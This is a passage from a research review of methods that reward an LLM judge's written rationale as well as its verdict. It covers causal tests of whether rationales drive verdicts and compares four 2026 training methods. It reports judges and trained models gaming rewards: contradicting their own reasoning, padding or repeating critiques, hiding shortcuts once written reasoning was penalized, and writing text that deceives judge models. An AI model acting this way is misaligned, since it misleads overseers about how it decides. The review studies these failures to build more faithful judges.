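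Their most useful test for this debate separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning written in each case, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\,[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

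The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The indirect effect removes the hint but keeps the reasoning it produced. Applied to a judge, with a planted label favoring answer A, the results might look like this invented example:

| Label shown to the judge | Rationale written | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| No | without the label | 30% |
| Yes | without the label | 40% |
| No | with the label | 65% |

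The label's direct effect is 10 points and its indirect effect is 35, so the label affects the verdict mainly through the rationale. This could be true even if the rationale never mentions the label and only calls A "more thorough".

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. This is good evidence that such reasoning can help produce the answer, but weaker evidence that it gives the real grounds for the answer. In the invented example, the phrase "more thorough" influences the verdict, but the judge wrote it because of a label.

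Zaman and Srivastava's objection also doesn't hold for the rationales that Marioriyad and colleagues tested. The judges in that study gave their verdict first, so the label couldn't have influenced the verdict through the rationale. The objection is stronger for judges like Con-J, which write the rationale first.

### What a reader can infer from agreement

If a rationale argues for A and the verdict is B, the stated reasons did not determine the verdict. The judge may have relied on its own reading of the answers, followed a cue or confused the two labels. A vague rationale can't have determined the verdict by itself either. Apart from grading errors, then, something other than the stated reasons determines the verdict at least as often as the rationale and verdict disagree.

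The rate of mismatches between rationale and verdict doesn't limit how often the verdict comes from something other than the rationale. A judge could choose every answer by its label and write praise to match, and its rationales would then agree with its verdicts 100% of the time. The Qwen team's judge wrote one-sided praise more often after label-only training, which would fit that pattern but would also fit a judge whose verdicts do come from its reasoning, when that reasoning is superficial.

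Agreement and causal dependence can therefore change by very different amounts, or even in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues' model became far less likely to follow a wrong rationale after training, but if its own rationales usually favored the right action, its agreement could have stayed high throughout. Con-J's agreement fell only slightly, which doesn't show whether its verdicts came to depend on its rationales much less than before or about as much. Swapping contrary rationales into both the released Con-J model and the untrained Qwen2 model it came from would be a fairly easy way to find out.

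## Whether rewarding the rationale restores agreement

If rationales drift from verdicts because training rewards only the verdict, rewarding the rationale as well should restore agreement. Four papers from 2026 trained judges this way and compared them with judges trained only on verdict labels. In all four, the rationales improved and the verdicts became at least slightly more accurate on average. Whether agreement recovered is much less clear, because none of the papers reports how often rationale and verdict agree for both kinds of judge.

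### Multiplying the two scores

Wang, Liu and colleagues, the Qwen team, turned their matching of a judge's reasons to human ones into a training signal. The reward is the product of a score for the reasons and the usual 1-or-0 score for the verdict:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k P_k\, m_k}{|R_h|} \times \mathbf{1}[v = v^*]$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 if it doesn't, $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, the score would be about 0.16. In either case, the score is zero if the verdict is wrong.

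An extra reason at the end of the list can earn credit and carries no penalty, and the team did not limit the list's length during training. They fixed the length for evaluation, so longer lists can't explain the improvement below. The accuracy figures are for the larger of their two judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Label-only | With rationale reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, RM-Bench (subtle errors and style biases) | 84.9% | 87.1% |
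| Accuracy, JudgeBench (hard knowledge and reasoning) | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Flaw: praises one answer without comparing | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The smaller 14B judge gained even more on JudgeBench, from 70.0% to 79.1%. During training, however, the two kinds of judge earned almost the same reward for their verdicts. The rationale reward helped little on the training questions and much more on new ones, as one would expect if the label-only judge had learned shortcuts that don't transfer.

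On creative writing, the rewarded judge recovered only 1.4 points more of the human reasons than the untrained model, and the reward mostly prevented a decline. The near disappearance of one-sided praise may also partly reflect a change in style. The human lists contain only problems, so a judge rewarded for matching them will learn to write criticisms.

### Rewarding the rationale alone

In another experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the verdict from the reward, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They call this reward hacking and conclude that training needs to reward both the rationale and the verdict.

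Ye and colleagues suspected that Con-J's rationales and verdicts became less consistent because training rewarded only the verdict. In this experiment, training rewarded only the rationale, and the two again became less consistent. The problem may therefore lie in rewarding either part by itself.

The algebra points the same way. Under label-only training, the rationale drops out of the expected reward. If the reward is instead a score $s(r)$ for the rationale, the verdict drops out:

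$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\, s(r) \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, r) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\, s(r)$$

The inner sum is 1 because the judge always picks one of the two answers. A judge could write an excellent case for A, choose B, and lose nothing. When the reward multiplies the two scores, neither part drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\, s(r)\, \pi(v^* \mid x, r)$$

Three hypothetical judges show the difference. Each writes a good rationale in 70 of 100 judgments and gives the right verdict in 70 of 100. A good rationale argues for the right answer and scores 1, while a bad one argues for the wrong answer and scores 0.

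| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rationale, right verdict | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Good rationale, wrong verdict | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Bad rationale, right verdict | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Bad rationale, wrong verdict | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Agreement | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Average reward, verdict only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average reward, rationale only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average reward, sum of the two | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
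| Average reward, product of the two | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Only multiplying the rationale score by the verdict score favors a judge whose rationales and verdicts agree. Adding the scores doesn't, because a judge can then get each one separately. Multiplying also removes the incentive to override a bad rationale, since a right verdict receives no reward if the rationale scores zero. The drawback is a sparser training signal, because the judge learns nothing from an item on which it never writes a good rationale, even if some of its verdicts are right.

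The example assumes that a high-scoring rationale always favors the right answer. Human lists often include faults in both answers, so a rationale can match such a list well without showing which answer is better. This may have contributed to the contradictions in the Qwen experiment. The algebra doesn't explain why they appeared either, since a reward that doesn't depend on the verdict allows contradictions but doesn't encourage them.

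Without a count of contradictions for the label-only judge, we cannot tell whether rewarding only the rationale made it contradict the verdict more often than rewarding only the verdict did.

### An all-or-nothing reward

*R-Align* uses a simpler version of the product. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its rationale as covering the decisive factors in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B checked the rationales during training because Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final results, would have cost too much to run on every judgment.

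The table shows spurious correctness for judges trained on the same data with the same settings. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive factors. The last column compares the two trained judges' accuracy.

| Judge and benchmark | Untrained | Label-only | *R-Align* | Accuracy, label-only → *R-Align* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% | 75.5% → 76.3% |
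| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 88.1% → 92.0% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% | 65.7% → 65.7% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% | 72.9% → 73.1% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% | 89.2% → 89.8% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% | 63.7% → 63.6% |

Spurious correctness fell below the untrained level in every row, so the reward did more than undo the harm of label-only training. Accuracy changed by less than a point in five of the six rows. With the 14B judge on HelpSteer3, correct verdicts with matching reasons rose by 13.9 points as a share of all comparisons, but correct verdicts overall rose by only 0.8 points. The judge mostly learned to give better reasons for choices that label-only training would also have got right.

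Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing, so the judges may have partly learned to write arguments like Gemini's. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the improvement is also large on HelpSteer3, where the references summarize human reviews.

These results give little evidence about whether rationales agree with verdicts. An accepted rationale should support the labelled answer, so when the verdict is also right, the two almost always agree. But most of the rejected rationales probably agreed with their verdicts too. For example, a rationale that calls the chosen answer "better formatted" gives a poor reason for choosing it but is still consistent with the verdict.

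### A bonus for matching human critiques

Both of those methods withhold the whole reward when the reasons are bad. Wang, Wang and colleagues are more lenient. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a right verdict always earns at least 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, c & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

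The bonus term $c$ is 1 if the judge's main criticisms are similar enough to a human reviewer's, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is at most 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three hypothetical judges would earn 1.05, 0.95 and 0.90. The reward still favors agreement, but less strongly than the product does. A judge that overrides a bad rationale keeps most of its reward.

Human critiques are scarce, so the team trained a separate scoring model to predict the reward from a judgment's text and used it on data that had only labels. A scorer trained only once became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, so they updated it at each step on fresh judgments of items with human critiques. Without the scorer, giving the bonus only on items with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus. The team attributes this to conflicting signals, since the same critique could earn extra reward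 on one item and none on another.

Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on all seven test sets. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores it lists with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The team also tried giving the bonus regardless of the verdict, which is equivalent to the sum in the table of hypothetical judges. Average accuracy was 62.8%, between the other two. Later in training, the judge's critiques stopped becoming more like the human ones and at times became less like them. The experiment did not measure agreement between rationale and verdict, but it further supports making credit for the rationale depend on the verdict.

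The bonus changed how the judge wrote. Its critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a label-only judge. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

To test whether the new critiques were also more useful, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise a model's answers using only the critiques as a guide. The revised programs solved 87.2% of the tasks on HumanEval+, a coding test, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the label-only judge. In math the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The evidence is modest, since the coding gain was only eight tasks out of 164. But unlike similarity scores, this test can provide evidence that a critique points to something worth changing, because only such a critique would help an editor.

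The method made each training step 26% longer for the 7B judge and 17% longer for the 32B judge, even though the scoring ran alongside other work.

### Comparing right verdicts with each other

Sun and colleagues avoid reference explanations altogether. They score a rationale's quality, $Q$, as the geometric mean of its soundness, its coverage of the important issues and its support for the verdict. They then combine $Q$ with the verdict score $O$, which is 1 or 0:

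$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

A judgment with a right verdict scores at least 0.67 and one with a wrong verdict at most 0.33, so a good rationale cannot make a wrong verdict score above a right one. For each item, the researchers collected three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts were right and others wrong, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments as a DPO pair.

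If all eight were right, the item would provide no training signal from labels alone. Sun and colleagues still paired the best and worst rationales when their quality scores differed by more than 0.25. For example, in the two judgments about the travel time of light, the rationale that pointed out the conversion error scores 0.98 and the one that accepted the wrong figure scores 0.49. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this kind.

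| | Label-only | With rationale quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The JudgeBench figures are lower than the Qwen team's partly because Sun and colleagues counted an item as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders.

The untrained model scored 0.206 on reference match, a measure from 0 to 1 that training never used. A judge trained without the pairs of right verdicts scored 0.221, and the full method scored 0.262. This improvement is more convincing than improvement on the score the method was trained for. But some of the gain could come from the extra training data that the pairs of right verdicts add, and if GPT-4o wrote many of the better rationales, the judge may partly be imitating a stronger model.

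### Which methods target agreement

Only one of the four methods scores whether a rationale supports the judge's own verdict. The other three reward rationales that match someone else's reasons, and encourage agreement indirectly by also requiring a correct verdict.

| Method | What it checks | Targets agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Match with human reasons | Indirectly |
| *R-Align* | Match with a reference's decisive factors | Indirectly |
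| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Match with human critiques | Indirectly, more weakly |
| Sun and colleagues | Soundness, coverage, support for the verdict | Directly |
| Zhao and Daumé | Support for the model's prediction | Directly |

In Sun and colleagues' method, if a rationale shows that A is better on every criterion but the verdict is B, the rationale's support score is zero. The quality score is a geometric mean that includes the support score, so it is also zero, however accurate the individual claims are. Such a judgment ranks last among judgments with the same verdict. But many pairs train the judge on something other than whether the rationale supports the verdict. In the pair about the travel time of light, for example, both rationales supported the verdict equally well.

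The closest available measure of agreement is the rate of non sequiturs, which fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. This is encouraging, but the non sequitur tag also covers faulty steps within a rationale. The rate also seems to depend heavily on the setup, since the Qwen team found non sequiturs in under 1% of reasons both before and after label-only training.

Zhao and Daumé used DPO to favor explanations with higher scores on PEX, their measure of how strongly an explanation supports a prediction. This targets agreement more purely than any of the judge methods. But their models predict first and explain afterward, so better agreement means only that the explanations fit the predictions better. Sun and colleagues report that ReflectRM, another 2026 method, trains judges on preferences between analyses. This will improve agreement only if those preferences depend partly on the verdict.

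Research on a different kind of consistency shows how targeting agreement itself can go wrong. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an AI's response broke any of 57 rules. Judges often found no violation when shown all the rules together, but found one when shown only the relevant rule. In one example, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when shown that rule alone, but found no violation when shown all 57.

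When the researchers had judges assess each rule in writing before giving an overall verdict, the verdict almost always followed from those assessments. But the assessments differed from the conclusions the same judge reached when it considered each rule separately. Checking only for agreement within a single response would have missed this difference.

The team then trained Gemma 4 31B with GRPO, rewarding overall verdicts that matched the model's original assessments of the individual rules. On new scenarios, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model could have earned the same reward by changing its assessments of the rules to fit its verdicts, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this. After training, 36.4% of the overall verdicts had changed, compared with only 3.7% of the assessments of individual rules.

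A reward for agreement between rationale and verdict would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, a judge that writes a sound rationale for A but tends to pick B could learn to write a worse rationale that supports B.

### Whether the reward changes only the text

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward what the judge writes, which may not reflect how it decides. A judge could learn to name the errors that reviewers care about and still choose whichever answer is longer. Multiplying the scores doesn't rule this out, because a judge that picks an answer first and then writes good reasons for it gets the same reward as one that reasons its way to that answer.

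*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

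Part of this applies to judges. Their graders reject remarks about style, so a judge could learn to stop mentioning length or formatting whether or not these still influence its choice. The Qwen team's figures on style-only reasons therefore don't show whether a judge ignores style or just doesn't mention it.

The cases differ in other respects. Google's penalty encouraged the model to leave something out, whereas a rationale reward encourages the judge to put something in, and the judge can't write that Answer 2 divides 96 by 16 incorrectly without having noticed the error. The rationale-reward methods also tie credit for the rationale to a right verdict, or rank right verdicts first. The accident is therefore a strong warning against penalizing bad reasons in isolation, and a weaker one against rewarding good reasons together with right verdicts.

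Wang, Wang and colleagues observed judges exploiting the reward for their critiques. At first, the reward measured only how many of the human criticisms the judge covered. The judge learned to write many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. The team switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant critiques, but after long training the judge began repeating the same critique. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts fell. The team then told the grader to check for repetition, which stops that particular exploit.

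Training pressure on the rationale made the verdicts worse in those runs, but there is also evidence that it can make them better. Sun and colleagues found that training raised the share of items on which Qwen3-8B chose the same answer in either order from 67.9% to 81.4%. The training pairs didn't directly reward this consistency, and a judge can't become less sensitive to order just by rewriting its reasons. Some of the change could come from the labels, but on JudgeBench, where the judge had to be right in both orders, it also beat the version trained only on labels.

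Rewarding rationales can therefore change verdicts as well as text. But the better rationales may not be the cause of the better verdicts, because the same weights produce both and training could improve them together. One way to test this is to insert rationales for the opposite verdict into a judge trained only on verdict labels and into one trained with rationale rewards, then compare how often each judge follows them.

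### Models trained by these judges

When a judge is used to train another model, the reward usually depends only on the judge's verdict. In *R-Align*'s experiments, the model being trained earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, and it never received the rationale. Better rationales can help such a model only if they come with better verdicts, especially on the unusual answers it produces as training pushes it toward higher reward.

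*R-Align* compares two judges whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on independent tests. When the judge was RRM-32B, the specialized judge with very high spurious correctness, the model's reward rose steadily while its test performance collapsed. The model seems to have learned to exploit the judge's superficial preferences. But the two judges differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows that accuracy isn't enough to make a judge reliable for training, without identifying what else RRM-32B lacked.

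The team then trained the same model with six versions of their own judges. It averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

| Judge | Untrained | Label-only | *R-Align* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Across these judges and RRM-32B, the average score of the model trained by each judge correlated at 0.947 with the judge's fidelity (the share of comparisons with both a right verdict and matching reasons) on HelpSteer3, and at only 0.366 with its accuracy. But there are only seven judges, and the contrast depends largely on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, and six judges are far too few to separate those. The pattern also doesn't hold between the untrained and label-only 14B judges. The label-only judge had lower fidelity, but the model it trained did slightly better.

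The other two teams that tested this also found better results with a rationale reward. Using the Qwen team's judge trained with the rationale reward produced a model that scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 62.0% for a model trained using the label-only judge. On the harder general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared their two trained models directly on Arena-Hard. Averaged over four judges, the one trained with the critique bonus won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its margin ranged from about 5 points with two of the judges to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. It also wrote shorter answers, so wordiness does not explain its lead.

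Arena-Hard relies on language models for grading, which is a serious weakness here. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how far such grades can mislead. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then used those judges to train other models and had GPT-OSS-120B assess the results.

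The models soon learned to exploit judges that gave a score without reasoning. The judge's scores kept rising while those from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. When the judge reasoned first, the models earned very high scores from both the judge and GPT-OSS-120B, but they did so by writing text that deceives language-model judges, not by answering well. One small Llama model used such text to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard.

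The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and were then trained on its scores with GRPO. The researchers found the first stage essential. It supervised the judges' rationales without rewarding them, and it made the judges much better indicators of what GPT-OSS-120B would prefer. But GPT-OSS-120B could be fooled too, and a rationale reward that relies on a model's judgment of good reasons could likewise pass on that model's blind spots.

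Nothing suggests that the Qwen team's model used such tricks, but its clearest gain came on the same creative writing test. Tests with checkable answers are better evidence, and *R-Align* includes several. Training with the 8B label-only judge lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 67.6% to 58.3%, while training with the 8B *R-Align* judge lowered it only to 64.2%. On a coding test, the model's score fell from 50.8% to 47.4% with the label-only judge and rose to 51.5% with the *R-Align* judge. With the 14B judges, the model trained using *R-Align* scored 2.4 points higher on the AIME than the one trained using labels only, but 0.7 points lower in coding. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model scored 26.9% with the 8B *R-Align* judge and 30.3% with the 8B label-only judge.
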